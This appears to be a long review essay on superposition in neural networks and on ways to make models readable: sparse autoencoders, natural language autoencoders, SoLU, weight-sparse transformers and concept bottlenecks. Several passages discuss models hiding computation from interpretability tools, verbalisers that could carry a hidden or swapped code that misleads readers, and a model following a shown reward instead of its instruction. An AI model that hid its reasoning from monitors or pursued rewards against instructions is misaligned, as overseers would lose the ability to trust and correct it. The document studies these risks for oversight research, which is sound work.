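Hänni and colleagues' network seems to beat the lower bound because it solves an easier problem. As Shi and colleagues explain, it always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

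Adler and Shavit's construction assumes that at most two input features are present at once. Their extension to v features multiplies the required network size by about v × 2^v × log m. With ten features present, that factor is about 10,000 even before the logarithm, which would cancel the advantage over one concept per neuron at any realistic size. Better constructions may exist, but nobody has proved that computing in superposition is as efficient with many features present as it is with two.

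The lower bound also implies that sharing neurons doesn't save much information. A neuron that computes one AND needs only two nonzero input weights, so a million such neurons need two million. Recording which inputs these weights connect to takes about m′ log m′ bits, the same order as the lower bound. The readable network therefore has many more neurons but takes roughly as much information to describe as one that shares neurons. But if it is built as an ordinary dense network, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, 100 times as many neurons means 10,000 times as many weights, nearly all of them zero.

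### Whether language models use the extra room

Language models have more token vectors at the output than dimensions to hold them. gpt-oss-120b has about 70 for every dimension of its residual stream, so these vectors have to overlap. Overlap doesn't by itself make a representation unreadable, because we still know which token each vector stands for. We have no such list for the directions inside the network.

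Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, link superposition to how loss falls as models grow. They trained toy networks like Elhage and colleagues' and controlled the amount of superposition in each. Networks with more superposition had lower loss at the same width, and their loss fell faster as width increased. With strong superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to width for a broad range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlap between feature directions is also inversely proportional to width. Without superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out, so it depends on how common those features are. If the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss under their theory falls as width^(−0.2). Halving the loss then takes 32 times the width, compared with twice the width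 under strong superposition. In the toy model, therefore, forbidding superposition raises the loss by a larger factor in wider networks.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width^(−0.91 ± 0.04), and the Chinchilla results imply an exponent of about −0.88. Both are close to the predicted value of −1. The overlaps between the models' token vectors also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width.

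This suggests that superposition affects how well real models perform. But Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured overlaps only in the output matrix, not in the intermediate layers, where most of the computation happens. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so part of the improvement may come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a theory of that part.

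The evidence about the middle of the network is less direct. Adler and Shavit cite Anthropic researchers who identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and judged that the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Giving each identified feature its own dimension would take a residual stream about 4,000 times as wide as gpt-oss-120b's. The count may be inflated, because it depends on sparse autoencoders, which can split one feature into several. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* suggests, more hopefully, that the concepts a capable model needs may largely be ones that people find meaningful. But even if people understood all twelve million features, a model with one feature per neuron would still need a neuron for each.

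It is harder to show that trained networks compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, and each neuron came to serve several features as the features became rarer. Shi and colleagues recount that Braun and colleagues (2025) later trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features, and got a lower loss than a network would get by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that without this mixing the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the unmixed task. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the others, but when training penalised large errors more heavily, it shared its neurons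 among all 100. A network that can compute in superposition may therefore not do so unless the training objective rewards it.

Finding a feature with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can extract the ANDs of the inputs from a wide enough network with random weights, even though the network was never trained to use them.

A neuron can have several meanings even when the network has enough room to represent each feature separately. A network can spread two features across the same two neurons while keeping their directions at right angles. Random starting weights can also steer several features towards the same neuron by chance. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much a shortage of room and these other causes each contribute in a trained model. Where a shortage of room isn't the cause, developers may be able to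 make neurons more readable without giving up any capacity.

### What more width would cost

Elhage and colleagues themselves question whether greater capacity means greater capability. They expect that a network in superposition performs like a much larger network with one feature per neuron, and that banning superposition without adding neurons would greatly reduce performance. But developers pay for arithmetic, and the number of neurons determines the amount of arithmetic only if every neuron runs on every token. Suppose a network did arithmetic only for the neurons that fire. Splitting a neuron for French text and chess notation into two would then add no arithmetic on most inputs, because at most one of the two would fire. Both would fire only when French and chess occur together, which is when sharing a neuron causes errors.

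Mixture-of-experts models go part of the way towards this. They divide their MLP neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks for each token. gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses only about 4% of its parameters at a time. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this. But idle experts still take up memory, and a whole block has to run even if only one of its neurons is needed. Experts also add neurons only inside the MLPs, so features that pass from one layer to another still have to share the residual stream.

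The most direct evidence that readability need not reduce capability comes from work by Kong and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues describe. Kong's group split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On Boolean logic tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and the network became more accurate, with the largest gains where neurons had been handling the most features. Widening several image classifiers in this way also improved them. These results would be expected if interference had been limiting the original networks and the extra neurons needed almost no extra resources.

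None of those networks was a large language model. Liu and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their own results and propose that developers encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. The two positions are compatible because Liu and colleagues compare networks of equal width, while Kong and colleagues let the width grow. Kong and colleagues also held the number of nonzero weights fixed, which doesn't fix the computing time needed for training. Sparse networks often run inefficiently on current hardware, so a readable network could be more accurate for its number of weights and still take more computing time to train.

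## What is lost when activations are translated into readable form

In theory, a dense representation can hold more information than a readable one. To find out how much a trained model depends on the difference, researchers can translate its activations into a readable form, translate them back, and let the model continue from the result. Whatever the readable form leaves out is then missing from the rest of the computation, and researchers can measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

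### Sparse autoencoders and the splice test

The usual translator is a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few entries from a long list of candidate features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version they built at OpenAI. If x is the residual stream at one position, the autoencoder computes

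z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc gives every feature on the list a score. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the k highest scores and setting the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec sums the directions of the remaining features, weighted by their scores, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error |x − x̂|², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The list has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so features that overlap in superposition can each have their own entry.

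Researchers often report reconstruction error as the share of variance explained. A share of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation. This score gives the most weight to the parts of the activation that vary most, which may not be the parts that matter most for the model's prediction. The splice test measures the effect on prediction directly. Researchers run the model up to a chosen layer, replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers and record how much the loss rises.

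OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million features and read GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Earlier work had used a different score, the share of the loss increase from zeroing the activations that a reconstruction avoids. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on this measure. The two results differ so much because zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, for example, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats. For a model with a reducible loss of 0.5 nats, the Chinchilla exponents imply that this is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about six or seven.

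Larger autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but probably not perfectly. Reconstruction error fell predictably as OpenAI's researchers added features, but their formula for this trend fit much better when it included a minimum error that more features could not remove. They suggest that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that a few directions cannot capture. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more features to reach the same error.

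### Translating a model and training one

The tenfold loss was measured by splicing the autoencoder into GPT-4, whose later layers had been trained on the original activations and not on imperfect reconstructions of them. A model trained with the autoencoder in place could learn to put its most important information into features the autoencoder preserves, and its later layers could learn to use the reconstructions. In this respect, the splice test overstates how much capability a readability constraint would remove.

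Researchers can close part of this gap by adapting the translator to the language model, without changing the model itself. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a few of them to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, so that training prioritizes reducing the errors that most affect those predictions.

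The splice test could also understate how much capability is lost. It makes a model readable at only one depth and leaves the layers before and after as opaque as they were. The spliced model also keeps everything it learned while it was unconstrained. A model that had to use a short list of features from the start might never learn some of what GPT-4 learned. The 10% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a constrained model would lose.

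### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer results come mostly from smaller models, so they don't show whether anyone could now translate a model like GPT-4 with less damage. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) worked with Pythia 160M. Splicing one sparse autoencoder into its residual stream raised the loss to about that of a version trained on 10% of the data. They also replaced one MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what an MLP does instead of copying an activation. This gave the loss of a version trained on 25% of the data. They expected that rewriting every MLP at once would leave the model completely unusable.

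Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the share of variance an autoencoder explains can be badly misleading. Many models give a few tokens enormous activations that hardly depend on the input. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer can lie along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction well can explain nearly all the variance while missing much of everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

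In models whose activations have one dominant direction, removing that direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage from splicing in its reconstructions by up to 44%. The improvement came entirely from a better autoencoder, so part of the measured loss was not caused by the limits of readable features.

Another of Delisle and Tan's results raises doubts about whether the features belong to the model at all. They trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points, and only 44% to 68% of the features in one had a close match in another, even with the dominant direction removed. The features without a match may still help with reconstruction, but they depend partly on the autoencoder's starting point.

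### Predicting from the explanations alone

A splice test counts every feature as readable, whether or not anyone can explain it. In an extreme case, an autoencoder with a separate feature for every possible activation could reconstruct each one perfectly, and nobody would learn anything from it. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that many of their features, especially those from GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. The 10% figure therefore depends partly on features that people could not read.

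A stricter test keeps only what the explanations capture. The OpenAI group tried this on the small model GPT-2, using simple patterns of tokens as explanations. They used the patterns to predict how strongly each feature would fire, passed the predictions through the decoder and ran the rest of the model on the output. This preserved more of the model's performance than an account based only on pairs of adjacent tokens did.

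Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a one-sentence description, in ordinary English, of each of the transcoder's 32,768 features. A second model, Llama 3 8B, read a description and a passage of text and predicted how strongly the feature would fire. When these predictions replaced all the actual activations, Pythia 160M did about as badly as when the researchers deleted the MLP's output.

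The descriptions failed mainly because they were too broad. A one-sentence description can tell a person roughly what a feature is about but still be far too vague to compute with. Only 32 features are active on any token, so if the guesser wrongly marks just 1% of the inactive ones as active, it adds more than 300 false features, ten times the number of real ones. In practice it wrongly marked about 20%, or some 6,500 features per token. Adjusting the guesses so that each feature fired about as often as it should removed many of these false alarms, but also many features that really were active.

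### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation in a passage of text, rather than one feature at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and presented it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then predicts the original activation from this description alone.

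Both networks first train on Claude's summaries of text. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its initial writing style.

The Anthropic researchers used this method to recover 60% to 80% of the variance in activations from Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. They recovered 71% for the open model Gemma-3-27B. The developer ceselder reports in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that the share recovered for another open model, Qwen3.6-27B, rose from 53% to about 78% during training.

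These percentages don't measure how much worse the models' predictions would be if they had to continue from the rebuilt activations. The missing 20% to 40% could be unimportant, or it could contain details that the next token depends on. One experiment suggests that rebuilt activations are hard to use in place of the originals. Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", and the researchers edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse. Replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme. To change it, they had to add the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation, which worked only about half the time.

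### Whether the words mean what they say

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To check whether their finished autoencoders relied on a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the meaning rather than the exact wording.

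Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing the meaning of the descriptions would change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the descriptions had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker interpretation, that the model may have reacted to the added vector as it would to a new instruction, because the vector contains the content of the edit.

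Other checks didn't depend on the reconstructor. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated into English. The descriptions also mostly matched the features that sparse autoencoders found.

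Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about details. Anthropic's researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and not trusting single claims.

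The same article describes an experiment showing that reconstruction depends little on whether the text is true. The experiment compared two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first recovered 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even in the first, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as training improved the reconstruction.

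False descriptions can work this well partly because they still quote the last token correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that token, reached 67%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that a verbaliser could satisfy its training objective just by repeating the text that produced the activation, so a good score does not require explaining what the model has worked out. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B, longer training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem.

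A better reconstruction score cannot establish what the words mean. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a relabelling argument. If a verbaliser swaps "California" and "Texas" in its text, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction will be exactly as good as before. But a person reading the text will get the state wrong each time.

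Denamganaï also tested how much a reader can learn from real descriptions. For conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, he gave a language model judge one true account of the conversation and several false ones that differed in a detail or two. Scores were scaled so that 0% was the score with mismatched evidence and 100% was perfect. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the descriptions, and at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions could identify which conversation an activation came from, but they had lost or garbled most of the details.

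However, the descriptions can also put into words information that the model had encoded but could not report when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's author and the period in which a book was written. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original passage.

The descriptions can also omit information that the activation contains. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran them without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect from the activation when it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information. The probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information later, but if it does, a model that had to continue from the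 description alone would lack it.

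## Experiments that force neurons and weights to be readable

A model can adapt to a readability constraint during training, but a finished model can't adapt to a translator inserted into it. Researchers have tested how much this helps by constraining neurons or weights during training and comparing the result with an ordinary network. Their estimates of the penalty range from none to a thousandfold increase in compute. The network could partly get around the constraint that had no penalty.

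### Neurons that respond to one class

People often explain image networks by pointing to neurons that respond to one kind of object. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they defined a neuron's class selectivity as

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most and b is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then made average selectivity part of the training objective:

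training loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α penalises them. The output layer was exempt because its neurons have to be selective.

The main experiment used the network ResNet18 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with 20 training runs for each value of α. Without the extra term, the network classified 51.6% of test images correctly and had an average selectivity of 0.35. Penalising selectivity until it fell to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, the network was still as accurate as the original, but stronger penalties reduced its accuracy. Even the weakest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy, and with α at 5 it fell to about 25%.

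Two other networks, ResNet20 and one similar to VGG16, also lost accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity. Penalising selectivity didn't improve their accuracy but reduced it only slightly. ResNet20's selectivity fell by a factor of about 20 while its accuracy dropped by about 2%. The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, so the researchers searched for the most selective combinations they could find. These also became less selective as the penalty grew.

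These results show that training for one kind of easily labelled neuron lowers accuracy, but class selectivity is a narrow measure of readability. Suppose a neuron detects wheels and responds equally to four classes out of ten and not at all to the others. Anyone could describe it, but a is 1 and b is one third, so its selectivity is only 0.5. Rewarding selectivity pushes the network to replace this neuron with separate ones for trucks, buses and so on. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from discouraging shared features that people can read.

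### Softmax linear units

Anthropic tried a gentler constraint on language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that produces the values of the MLP neurons. Their replacement, called SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives larger numbers disproportionately large shares. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share leaves the list (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. This weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than one with its own neuron, which discourages superposition.

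SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. Closing this gap would take roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters, and the same multiple of training compute if the amount of data stayed fixed.

The Anthropic researchers then added LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread, after SoLU. This eliminated the loss of performance. They trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each performed like an ordinary model whose size was within 5% of its own, which in most cases meant a difference of no more than 0.01 nats. Training was less than 1% slower.

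To judge readability, some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages that made it fire strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. They examined only 60 neurons from each model, so the gap is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

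The LayerNorm probably restored performance partly by allowing superposition again. Softmax makes neurons compete by dividing all their values by a common total. The LayerNorm cancels that division, because its output stays the same when all its inputs shrink by the same factor. SoLU still favours large values over small ones, but when no neuron fires strongly, the LayerNorm restores the strength of a feature spread thinly over many neurons.

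One researcher looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU had made some features easier to read while hiding others, and that someone who looked only at SoLU's output might believe they understood everything. They still considered SoLU an improvement, but later became more pessimistic about their readability test, which looked only at strong activations.

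### Gwern's objection

The writer Gwern drew a harsher conclusion in a comment on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a LessWrong summary of the work: "The only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model." Gwern asked whether every interpretability method ends up encouraging networks to hide their real computation behind apparent simplicity, and compared this to CycleGAN, an image-conversion network that learned to hide information in its pictures.

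Gwern also suspected that the field selects for such failures. Researchers look for methods that make models readable with almost no loss of performance. Some models may meet both conditions only because the methods are too weak to detect what Gwern called "protective camouflage".

A defender could reply that SoLU models were trained only to predict text, so nothing rewarded them for looking readable. Hidden features survived because the LayerNorm let them through to the next layer. Without the LayerNorm, the constraint clearly hurt the models' performance. On this view, the danger comes from constraints that leave a bypass and tests that cover only part of what one layer passes to the next. Designers can set unwanted values exactly to zero instead of making them small. They can also switch off everything outside the part they claim to understand and check whether the model still behaves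 the same way.

This reply doesn't address the selection effect. If a constrained model performs exactly as well as an ordinary one, researchers have reason to check whether it bypasses the constraint before concluding that readability did not reduce performance.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI presented transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also zeroed roughly three quarters of the activations. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept across many of them.

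The sparse model has one deliberately dense part, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. The table is easy to read however many entries it has, and it handles common pairs of tokens so the sparse weights don't have to store them.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple Python tasks to test how readable the models were. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations. For example, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and with "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the network frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

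The circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. When the researchers froze a circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on that circuit's task collapsed.

The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe completely. Python allows single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The model does this in two steps:

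1. At the opening mark, the first MLP activates two neurons. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks back through the text. It uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one makes it predict a single mark.

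The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone might have understood it without knowing the task in advance. That looks much harder for their circuit for counting nested brackets, because its six channels have 283 connections.

The bracket circuit is a better test of readability because the researchers' account of it predicted a mistake. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average, causing the model to close only one bracket when a nested list needs two. The complete, unpruned model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. These were favourable cases, since the researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and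 spent about a day on each. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Why larger models do better and why scaling stalled

In a model of fixed size, keeping more nonzero weights lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. A wider model can do everything a narrower one can, because it can leave its extra neurons unused. Doubling the width also lets the same connections spread over twice as many neurons. Each neuron then has half as many connections on average, and two concepts that shared a neuron can have one each. Longer training lowered the loss too, but it generally made the circuits larger.

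A developer who wants a more capable sparse model will eventually have to add nonzero weights and then widen the model further to keep it readable. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights has 50 billion weights in total, including zeros, and the current training method has to store and process all of them. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues call it an unsolved challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing readability. They also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case widening the models wouldn't keep them readable.

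### The cost of the constraint and the cost of the hardware

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar capability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Some of the extra compute is due to the sparsity constraint, and some is due to chips and software designed for dense matrices.

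Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, nearly all of the fast units' multiplications are by zero. The slower units can skip the zeros, so judging by speed alone, they should be the better choice once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the OpenAI researchers found that the slower units were more efficient only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time.

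Skipping zeros helps less in training. For each weight matrix, a training step involves three multiplications of similar size: one computes the layer's output, one passes the error back to earlier layers, and one computes how each weight should change. The third remains dense because the method chooses which weights to keep from all of them, including those now at zero. Even if the other two took no time, these multiplications would be only three times faster overall. The researchers think they could approximate the third, but they prioritized quick experiments over this kind of engineering.

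The constraint alone accounts for only the extra compute a sparse model would need on an ideal machine that does no work for zeros. The range of 100 to 1,000 doesn't isolate this amount, which could be much smaller. In Kong and colleagues' experiments with small networks, splitting neurons without adding nonzero weights even improved accuracy. No real chip can avoid all work for zeros, though. Gao and colleagues point out that sending each weight separately to where it is needed takes extra wiring, which occupies space that can't be used for arithmetic. A company training such a model would have to pay for both the compute the constraint requires and the hardware's inefficiency.

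OpenAI's researchers propose using sparse models up to about the capability of GPT-3, a model from 2020, for research. They hope to find circuit patterns in these models that dense models share. Leo Gao later wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the guarantee of sparse interactions comes "at a terrible cost". He accepts the downside of having to train a special model because it makes the circuits clean.

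### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the OpenAI result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some did, and by a smaller margin.

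Drori then searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, the search had evidently built a circuit for it out of unrelated parts. Some nodes also meant different things in a circuit and in the full model. One appeared to classify questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

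In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori used only sentences about a man and a woman to search for circuits. On those sentences, a circuit can also succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. That shortcut always fails when the two people are of the same gender. The full model got 81% of these same-gender sentences right, but many of the circuits got almost none right.

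This is nearly the reverse of Gwern's worry that a model could hide a complicated computation behind a simple surface. Here, the researchers' search produced a simple explanation that didn't match the model. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. He also replaced unused activations with zeros, whereas OpenAI used averages, which he thinks may give larger but more faithful circuits. The bracket experiment avoids much of this criticism because the predicted mistake appeared in the full model.

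Another way to avoid the problem is to study single weights without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published in July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight at a time to zero and recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those positions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To pass, a rule had to meet two conditions: restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions.

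| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly made single weights easier to explain, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the better model still failed the test. The share of explainable weights may be higher than measured, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The percentages also depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, though the ranking of the four models doesn't. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the rule describes when the weight matters, not what it computes.

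### Cheaper routes to sparse models

Several groups have tried to get the benefits of sparsity without training a large weight-sparse model from scratch. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and linked the two with bridges, small learned maps that translate activations between them at every stage. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Bridges help researchers read the dense model but don't constrain it. Training the sparse model still takes a lot of compute, so the researchers suggest training it only on a narrow subject such as deception.

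*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) made the neurons' activity sparse and left the weights dense. The main model has five layers and was trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer can be active on any token. The rest are exactly zero, so a LayerNorm couldn't scale them back up as it did with SoLU. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on its strongest activations, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The constraint covers only the MLPs, so attention and the residual stream could still carry features in superposition.

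Korznikov and colleagues found that going from 64 active neurons to 8 takes only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant, and they suggest that very sparse models may therefore not have to sacrifice performance. That figure compares two sparse models. A dense model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth of the 8,192 that the model with 8 active neurons needed. The sparse model has to calculate all 8,192 values to find the eight largest, so it can save work only in the next step. Even if it skipped every inactive neuron in that step, its MLPs would do about four times as much arithmetic as the dense model's at inference. This is far less than the 100- to 1,000-fold increase for sparse weights, but it comes from a tiny model with a weaker constraint.

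A third approach starts with a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, so that

W ≈ A × B

Each number passed from A to B becomes a unit with few connections, which researchers can switch off separately. Finding the two matrices took less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to train equally accurate replacements. At equal accuracy, the resulting circuits also typically had fewer connections. Yan and colleagues applied the method to one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B. They also applied it to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, where they had to retrain the remaining weights to stop errors from accumulating. The method avoids the cost of sparse training, but a unit with few connections doesn't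 necessarily stand for anything a person would recognise.

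## Models that must predict through named concepts

People still have to work out what each neuron or weight in a sparse network means. Developers can avoid that work by writing a list of concepts first and training the model to predict through them.

### From input to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard version of this design, the concept bottleneck model. One function, φ, gives the input x a score for each named concept, and a second function, ψ, computes the answer y from the scores c alone:

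x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c)

If ψ is linear, the answer is a weighted sum of concept scores. A model that identifies birds might give a photograph 0.9 for "black feathers" and 0.1 for "webbed feet", and a person could see how much each score counted towards "raven".

Training uses two losses, so every example needs labels for both the concepts and the answer. The concept loss compares φ's scores with the concept labels, and the prediction loss compares ψ's output with the correct answer. Developers can train the two functions together or one at a time.

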